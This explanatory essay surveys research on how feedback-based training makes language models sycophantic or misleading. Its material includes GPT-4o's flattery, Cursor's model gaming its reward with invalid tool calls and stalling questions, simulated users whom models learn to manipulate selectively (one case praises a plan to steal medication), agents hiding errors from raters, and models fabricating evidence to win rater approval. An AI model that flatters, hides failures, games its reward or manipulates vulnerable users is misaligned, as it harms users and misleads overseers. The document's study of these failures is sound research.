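OpenAI reported that it gave users' ratings more influence in training an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

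OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company gave the details on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how OpenAI used fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations.

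In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It blamed the combination rather than users' ratings alone because each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

The formula for the odds of agreement shows how harmless-looking changes could add up to a large one. In an invented example, the combined reward for a flattering answer is 0.5 points below the reward for a candid one, the starting model flatters 20% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Three changes each raise the reward for flattery by 0.2 points.

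| Changes included | Flattery's reward relative to candour | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.2% |
| Any one | −0.3 | 1.2% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 8% |
| All three | +0.1 | 40% |

A team that tested the three changes one at a time would find flattery in about one answer in eighty and could easily approve them all.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and their reactions are compared with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence because the tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model to get better ratings.

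Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. It also reports that management preferred this version because users came back to it more often.

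OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes try new models on volunteers first. These measures affect which models get released but don't change the training reward. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in the reward. If it measures satisfaction by counting return visits, the reward could favour sycophancy too, since Cheng and colleagues found people more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

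User ratings may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved version of models whose whole training process is public, and found that it appeared to arise mainly in pre-training and in supervised fine-tuning on example answers, rather than in the later training on preferences. This is compatible with the formula, since training on ratings multiplies whatever rate of agreement the model already has. The study doesn't settle what happened to GPT-4o, because the preference training it examined generally uses annotated pairs of answers rather than live ratings, and OpenAI's updates involve new fine-tuning as well as new rewards.

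### What Meta and Cursor measured

OpenAI did not publish the weights on its reward signals, but Han and colleagues published theirs for an experiment on Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a message, and do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) for all three versions and varied only the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

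| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The estimate of the smaller rise in hearts is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%, but the larger rise is well established. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, but that description is too favorable for the version that gained 28%.

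The farewells arose because people often give a heart as they finish a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as others to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not suggested leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model for hearts tended to penalize justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

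The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and none of the changes amounts to manipulation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be less likely to check what they are told. Han and colleagues looked for changes by reading samples and running a sentiment classifier, and they acknowledge that these methods can miss subtler changes.

At Cursor, a rule for cleaning the training data led a model to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. An honest attempt at a hard task could earn a negative reward, but an invalid call carried no penalty because it removed the example from training. They fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

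Cursor also based part of the reward on the edits the model made, and nothing penalised the model for code it did not write. The model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. This was harder to recognise as a fault because clarifying questions are often useful, but the rate of editing was falling steeply, and the developers changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when something is wrong. This is plausible for code, since bad code tends to break and Cursor can measure whether a programmer keeps an edit. It is much less plausible for personal advice, given that the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were more satisfied than average.

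### Experiments with simulated users

Companies mix users' ratings with other rewards and can't ethically test how much harm training on ratings alone would do. Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users, building four settings in which the user's approval was the only reward. Their experiments are the main controlled evidence.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned |
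|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A problem such as gambling or drinking, and a wish to give in to it | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, which fails where the user can't see it | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To play down the risks, so that the user was more likely to go ahead |
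| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Each round of training went as follows.

1. The current model talked with simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the openings of these conversations, about 128,000 in all.
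2. A language model playing the user rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged over the ratings it might have given, weighting each by its probability.
3. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
4. They updated the model on these two sets, then returned to the first step with the new model.

The update used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs no paired comparisons. Let $h$ be the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under a reference model. Let $z$ be an estimate of the average of $h$ over the model's own answers. Leaving out the weights that balance the two sets, the losses are

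$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(h - z)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - h)\big)$$

Training reduces the first loss by raising the probability of approved answers by more than the average drift, and the second by making disapproved answers less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer whose probability has already changed a lot has little further effect.

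The starting model rarely gave harmful answers outside the action-advice setting, so training had little to reinforce at first. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, probably partly because the thumbs-up ratings were relative. The top sixteenth of answers counted as approved even if every answer was responsible, and the approved answers might be only slightly warmer about the user's plan than the rest. The next round then started from a slightly warmer model.

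In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep colleagues from noticing.

### How training singles out a few users

Many people in therapy talk value being told a hard truth and wouldn't reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided these users into two groups. Gameable users, who can be led by harmful means to give good ratings, had profiles that described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The other users were described as independent and rated harmful encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

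An invented example shows why this earns the most reward. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of them 10% and 80% of the time. With 2% of users gameable, the average approval is:

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages gameable users and is honest with the rest | 80.2% |

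The tailored policy leads by only 1.2 points, but the incentive to tailor can still be strong because the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt shows that the user is gameable, encouragement has an advantage of 0.6 on that prompt. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of encouragement by about 400. Having fewer such users gives the model fewer examples to learn from but leaves this incentive unchanged.

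The rarity of gameable users gives more protection when the model can't tell who they are. In the example, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 54%, because other users rate it very low. Only 2% of users are gameable, so to reach 54% the model would need a clue about 57 times as common among them as among other users.

A profile that calls someone gullible is an obvious clue, so Williams and colleagues tried subtler ones. In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage people who liked red and to be careful with people who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with the gullibility profiles. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more cautious at first.

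In another test, both kinds of user began with identical information, so the model could tell them apart only by their responses during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. However, half of the users in these additional tests were gameable. The tests do not show that a model could identify gameable users from conversation alone if they made up only 2% of users, and the calculation above suggests that this would be much harder.

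Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a model displays only when its input contains a particular trigger. Usually an attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data. Here the trigger was a type of user, and the behaviour emerged from ordinary optimisation of ratings. Like a backdoor, the behaviour is hard to find because a test will miss it unless the prompts resemble those users. The standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks mostly missed it.

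The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training. In its reasoning, the model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and often said it was willing to deceive the user for the user's own good. It rarely stated a harmful aim. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so these passages cannot establish intent. They do suggest that asking such a model to reason first would not correct its behaviour, and in these experiments it almost never did.

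### How far the simulations carry over

Parts of the set-up were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice scenario, users who did something harmful had a good experience and rated the later conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues also constructed the thumbs ratings from the simulated scores, because the language model playing the user was bad at giving a thumbs-up only occasionally, as real people do. They acknowledge most of these limitations. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it happens.

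They also argue that simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones, since 2% was enough. Some evidence supports this. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 ordinary conversations with Claude, and their data on thumbs ratings suggest that some users reward answers that may harm them. But vulnerable people are not necessarily gameable, and the argument also requires the model to recognise the minority, which is easier when a product keeps a memory of each user, as ChatGPT does.

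Model size does not seem to explain the results. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although they had tuned the training less carefully for them. These models are all small by current standards, and a more capable model might be better at recognising gameable users but might also have stronger safety training to overcome. The pattern does not depend on KTO either, since a simpler method that imitated only the best-rated conversations gave similar results more slowly. The researchers expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not clearly increase harm.

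More importantly, nothing else counted towards the reward in these experiments, unlike in commercial training. Meta and OpenAI combine users' approval with other signals, and a decent safety reward would presumably outweigh a gameable user's approval of stealing medication. It might not outweigh approval of milder flattery, which may barely affect a safety reward. Williams and colleagues found that mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to prevent the harm, and that filtering out bad conversations only partly worked. Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to offset the hearts, but safety scores still fell at both weights they tried.

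## Choosing raters and deciding what they can see

A company can choose the people it pays to judge answers, though not its users, and it can decide how much those paid raters see of what the model did. Both decisions change the reward because they change which answers score well.

### What a screening test selects for

Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's raters with a screening test. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers judged a small set of answers themselves, measured how often each candidate agreed with them, and kept the candidates who agreed most. This weeds out people who are careless or misunderstand the task. But because the test rewards agreement with the researchers, it also favours candidates who share their mistakes.

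Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidates are biased toward confident wording. They choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 70% of the time, while the other candidates do so 40% of the time, so an unscreened pool would choose it in 55% of comparisons. If the researchers share the bias, biased candidates might pass the test twice as often as the others. They would then make up two thirds of the pool, which would choose the confident wrong answer in 60% of comparisons. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model initially gives such answers 20% of the time, the formula for the best policy gives a final rate of 94% with screening and 65% without it.

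The same test can also do a lot of good, depending on whether the researchers who wrote the answer key can see through confident wording. If they can, and candidates with the weakness pass half as often as the rest, the wrong answer wins only 50% of comparisons and its rate stays at 20%.

Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they have no shared blind spots, because people who share a blind spot will agree about it. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them or using their judgements for training. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters did (72.6%).

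The second group was meant to test whether the model's answers would also please people it had not learned from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, because the model has an incentive to exploit quirks in their judgements. A fresh group can reveal a quirk peculiar to the first one, but it is much less likely to reveal a weakness shared by most people, or by most people who work for those vendors.

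Anthropic selected its raters differently. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) identified the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data and assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They did not use any measure of agreement about which answers were helpful or harmless. They conjectured that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also judge its answers well. Conversation quality was also easy to assess by reading.

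That may be true, but good writers probably also share a taste for good writing. Raters chosen for their writing might forgive an error in an articulate and elaborate answer, while raters chosen for agreement with the researchers would tend to forgive whatever the researchers forgive. This is an inference from the selection criteria, not a measured result.

There is better evidence that Anthropic's raters did share a preference for evasive replies to harmful requests. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, the trained assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The raters were presumably trying to be responsible, and each evasive reply may have seemed the safer of the two, but training on those choices made the assistant evasive more generally.

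Instructions can also change what raters reward. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The researchers presume this is why their models became somewhat more honest. This safeguard takes little effort, but it can only reduce the lies that raters notice.

In a small pool, one person's habit can also noticeably change how the model talks to everybody. If 20 people supply 80% of the comparisons, each supplies about 4% on average. Suppose one of them always picks the answer that contains some harmless mannerism, and everyone else is indifferent to it. Answers with the mannerism then win 52% of comparisons against answers without it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is enough to raise the mannerism's rate from 20% to 36%.

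### When the model can tell who is judging

A standard reward model receives no information about the rater, so it learns roughly the average judgment of all the raters. A trick that pleases one rater in ten and annoys the rest gets a low score, but a confident tone or an invented statistic can still score well because it persuades most people.

How anonymous a rater is depends on who wrote the prompt. Any clues in InstructGPT's prompts were mostly about customers, who did not rate the answers. Anthropic's raters held the conversations and chose between the answers, so everything they had typed, including their opinions and phrasing, was in the prompt when the model wrote the answer they would judge. Similar clues revealed which users were gameable in the simulations described above. About 20 people supplied most of the data, so a model could in principle learn to recognise individual raters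 by their style, although Bai and colleagues do not report that theirs did.

Raters can lose some anonymity even if they never talk to the model. A developer may sensibly send medical questions to doctors and programming questions to programmers. But the topic of the prompt then indicates what sort of person will judge the answer, and the policy can learn to answer medical questions in whatever way impresses doctors.

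One remedy is to have someone other than the user rate each conversation, so that the clues in it describe the user rather than the rater. The rater then has to guess what the user wanted, as InstructGPT's raters did, and may approve an answer that only looks like what the user would want.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also misjudge an answer because they did not see the work behind it. For example, when ChatGPT searches the web, users can rate the reply without seeing everything the model read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards in cases like this.

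Let $s$ be everything that happened and $o$ the part of it that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each course of events $s'$ that could have produced that view. If $G(s)$ is the true value of what happened, the value it appears to have is an average over everything the rater thinks possible:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

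Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. Where the apparent value is higher than the true one, the difference is the rater's overestimation error. Where it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with a reference policy that is truly the best available:

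- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better to the rater than the reference does, and the rater overestimates it by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the policy by less than the reference, but the policy is truly worse. It gives up something of real value in order to make its work look good.

They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, as long as the truly best policy does not also look best.

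Their main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads only the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The rater considers a hidden failure worse than a visible one, by 1 point in the version worked out here.

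A log that mentions only the driver is therefore ambiguous. The agent may have stopped after the driver, which is worth 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the failure, which is worth −5. A rater who considers both equally likely will value that log at −2. The table gives average values for two situations. In the first, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log hides a failure. In the second, those chances are 10% and 90%.

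| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value, first situation | Apparent value, first situation | True value, second situation | Apparent value, second situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the agent should try it and show any errors. However, the rater values a visible failure at −4, while a hidden one appears to be worth −2, so hiding errors has the highest apparent value and training selects that policy. The rater overestimates the policy's value by 1.5 points on average, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation.

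If the next step has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious rater thinks the silent log probably hides a failure and values it at −4.4. The agent therefore gets a higher rating by making an attempt that will probably fail, where the rater can see it. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the real value by 3.5 points.

Training raters to distrust silent logs can stop the agent from hiding errors, but it leads to the best policy only when CUDA has a good chance of installing. With these values, the agent no longer gains from hiding errors once the rater's suspicion exceeds five sixths, or about 83%, because a silent log then looks worse than an open failure. If the chance of installing is below one third, the best policy is to stop, and Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion will make training produce that policy.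 Below five sixths the agent hides its failures, and above that it openly attempts installations that will probably fail.

Too much trust also causes problems. In their second example, the agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install another package, worth 5 more, with a 50% chance of success. By default the log shows only errors, so a silent log could mean that the second installation worked or that the agent never tried it. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 5.5 points. The agent can earn that rating by stopping after it installs Python, although its work is then worth only 1 point. If the rater is only 10% sure, the agent turns on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, even though the rater dislikes reading long logs.

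These examples are deliberately small, and they assume that the rater's beliefs stay the same however the policy behaves. This assumption matters because a rater who knew exactly what the policy did and reasoned perfectly would value it correctly on average, leaving nothing to exploit. Raters who keep working with a model may learn some of its habits, but they can hardly learn how often it hides failures if those failures stay hidden.

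Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for the rater's limited view by building the rater's beliefs into the reward model. In simulations where they knew those beliefs exactly, this method found the best policy in three of four cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices cannot be used to infer how differently the rater would value the two. The method is also harder to apply outside a simulation, where developers do not know their raters' beliefs exactly.

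A simpler approach would be to show raters more, such as the full record of what the agent did or the verdict of a lie detector. But a full record can run to thousands of lines, and a rater with a few minutes for each answer will still see only part of it.

### Raters with little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters who had the means to check an answer but little time. In one task, from the reading test QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, from the programming test APPS, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the raters' judgments were right.

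The researchers screened the raters and paid them more for correct judgements. For the reading task, they hired 45 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and kept 35 after a trial. They dropped those who were wrong too often, especially if they simply went along with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

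These raters judged answers from before and after RLHF, but they did not supply the training reward. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study usually tried only two or three simple tests.

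| Task and reward | Rise in answers that raters approved | Wrong answers accepted as right | All judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved more answers after the models were trained, although the models were hardly any more accurate. To see whether mistakes had become more convincing, the researchers looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters accepted far more of the wrong answers given after training. Most raters got worse at judging answers, including 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Lack of effort does not explain it either, because the programmers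 spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

In the reading task, the trained model's wrong answers came with better fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. The starting model's arguments sometimes supported one answer before concluding with the other, which raters noticed. In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that raters wrote. One faulty program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its rater could easily find the mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

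Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for matching the answer key. These models became more accurate and misled raters much less. The models therefore became misleading because the reward came from an evaluator who could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, not because of reinforcement learning by itself.

### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a consequence of ordinary training and stressed that nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this. They had planned to build on the study, reran part of it, and noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then went through the published code.

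Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each story to a small fraction of its length before passing it to the model during training. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that in 86–88% of the examples the passage did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Chandna and colleagues consider it natural that the model learned to be persuasive, since it could not learn to be right.

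The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check even if the model gains nothing from confusing them.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

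Chandna and colleagues also cut the text again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that the missing text had prevented the model from learning the task. But reward hacking, which they define here as reward going up while accuracy goes down, did not return, so the cuts alone do not explain the original result. The older model or the style of prompting must also have contributed, but they did not separate the effects of those two.

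In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defended both features. They said that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may run into the same problem. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, they said, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also argued that whether deception is intended is a matter of degree, and stood by their claim that the deception in their study was unintended.

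The argument about time has some force, since hurried raters skip checking long documents. But the study's own raters had the passage and three minutes to consult it, which is more than the reward models had. Some of the judgements behind the specialised reward model also came from better-informed people, since judges in the earlier study that supplied them could see which quotations in an argument really came from the story. The truncation is harder to defend as a model of normal practice, because a developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would fix it. The original paper mentioned neither feature, so its readers could not take them into account.

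In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the reading experiment with the specialised reward model or the training on programming problems. They mainly measured accuracy, but a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. Their improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether people find those mistakes harder to catch than the ones it made before training.

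The original measurements of human judgement still stand for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. People who could see the passage accepted many more wrong answers from these models after training than before. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF with paid raters would produce an effect this large. Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings. They question how far it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

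The two sets of results are fairly consistent in light of the theory of partial observation. Without access to the story, the reward model could reward only persuasive arguments. When both the reward model and the policy had access to it, accuracy improved a great deal. Because Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both at once, we cannot tell from their experiment how much of the improvement came from the better-informed reward model.

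### Whether expert raters would help

More expert raters should notice more mistakes, and this would lower the reward for those mistakes. The mistakes that experts also miss are a different matter. Suppose a model facing a hard question can admit that it is unsure, make a crude error or make a subtle one. Ordinary raters approve of the admission 40% of the time and of either error 60% of the time. Experts approve of the admission equally often, but of crude errors only 10% of the time and of subtle ones 50%. If an approval counts as a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

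| Type of answer | Before training | After training on ordinary raters | After training on experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits being unsure | 80% | 35% | 85% |
| Crude error | 15% | 49% | 1% |
| Subtle error | 5% | 16% | 14% |

In this invented case, the experts are worth their fee because errors make up 15% of answers instead of 65%. But subtle errors are almost three times as common as they were before training, and nearly all the remaining errors are the kind that experts accept half the time. A developer who used the same experts to test the model would underestimate its error rate.

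The evidence on how much experts catch and how much they miss is indirect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people highly skilled at persuasion. Each model or expert held a text conversation with a member of the public and tried to change that person's opinion on a question of British policy. The researchers compared opinions before and after. The experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

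The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the fundraisers. These experts were rival persuaders, and the people being persuaded were volunteers from an online survey panel, so the study does not show that an AI can persuade an expert to approve a bad answer.

Persuading someone also differs from passing a rater's review. The participants were discussing political questions that have no answer key, and nobody asked them to check anything or told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A rater knows the task is to judge the answer, may have the source material, and can reject an answer that seems doubtful. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, so the results show that models can persuade people but not whether training on ratings would lead them to do so.

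Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in the conversations and found that participants could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with the participant's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up ($r = 0.05$). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. If raters who have no time to check claims resemble these participants, false claims will earn nearly as much reward as true ones.

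The models' lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the political issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). These figures compare models with human persuaders, so they do not measure how well knowledgeable people resist persuasion in general. Even the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public, with far less expertise than the specialists a company might hire.

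The models' advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information they could produce. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A rater with ten minutes might check a handful of claims, but not 37. Limiting the length of answers or giving raters more time for each one might therefore help as much as choosing better-qualified raters, though nobody in this study was rating answers for training.

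When raters give feedback may also matter. Among participants who took a second survey five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, when its persuasive effect is likely to be strongest. This is one argument for collecting feedback after outcomes are known.

None of these studies changes only the pool of raters and then measures how manipulative the trained model becomes. Wen and colleagues say they did not compare raters of different ability. Ouyang and colleagues used their unscreened raters to evaluate a model but did not train one on their judgements. The effects of selecting raters for agreement, good writing or expertise are therefore predictions based on how training works, and have not been tested directly.

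Such a test would be expensive but not complicated. Researchers would train the same starting model on the same prompts several times, each time with a different pool of raters, and then compare how often evaluators approve each model's wrong answers. The questions would need known answers, as in QuALITY and APPS, and the evaluators would have to come from outside all of the training pools. Otherwise, a model that had learned to exploit one pool's weaknesses would look improved to evaluators from that pool.

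## Filtering training data and adding lie detectors

Developers can keep the same raters and users but control which of their judgements reach the model. They can mix in examples of safe behaviour, discard conversations that look harmful, or have someone check suspicious answers more carefully. Williams and colleagues tried the first two methods with their simulated users, whose approval was otherwise the only reward. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the third, using a lie detector to choose which answers to check.

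### Mixing in safety data

Training on users' ratings can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so an obvious precaution is to keep repeating that training. In each round, Williams and colleagues added comparisons from HH-RLHF, or from PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar public dataset, to the conversations with simulated users. They put the preferred answer from each comparison in the approved set and the rejected answer in the disapproved set. They hoped the model would then produce harmful answers so rarely that users' ratings would have little harmful behavior to reinforce.

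Adding safety data to the training data made little difference. In the therapy setting, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour when safety data made up 75% of the total. Harm fell slightly in some other settings, and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset did not help much more than the HH-RLHF dataset.

One likely reason is that the two kinds of data seldom conflict. A comparison about a request for lock-picking instructions gives a model little information about how to treat a gullible user who wants permission to gamble. The model can therefore be careful on the prompts in the safety data and still collect high ratings from gameable users.

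The safety data did improve the model's scores on standard tests. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy. The first measures how far the model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. They also used a toxicity test, in which the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times and fails on a sentence if any completion is toxic.

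| Training | Change in sycophancy and toxicity scores |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | Rose a little |
| Therapy talk, 2% of users gameable | No change |
| Booking assistance | No change |
| Political questions | Rose a little |
| Action advice | Sycophancy fell |
| Therapy talk with HH-RLHF data added | Fell a lot |

All of these models had become more harmful in the setting where they trained. The therapy model trained with HH-RLHF looked much better on the tests than the one trained without it, but was about as harmful to gameable users. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

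The harmful behaviour carried over to kinds of problem that were not in the training data, and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give action advice consistently lied about bookings. The test prompts lacked the cues that brought the behaviour out, and Williams and colleagues guessed that the scores would get much worse if every prompt also described the user as gameable.

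Drawing test prompts from the therapy conversations would not be enough if only 2% of users were gameable. A sample of 400 conversations would contain about eight with gameable users. If the model harmed all eight and nobody else, the overall rate of harm would rise by two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

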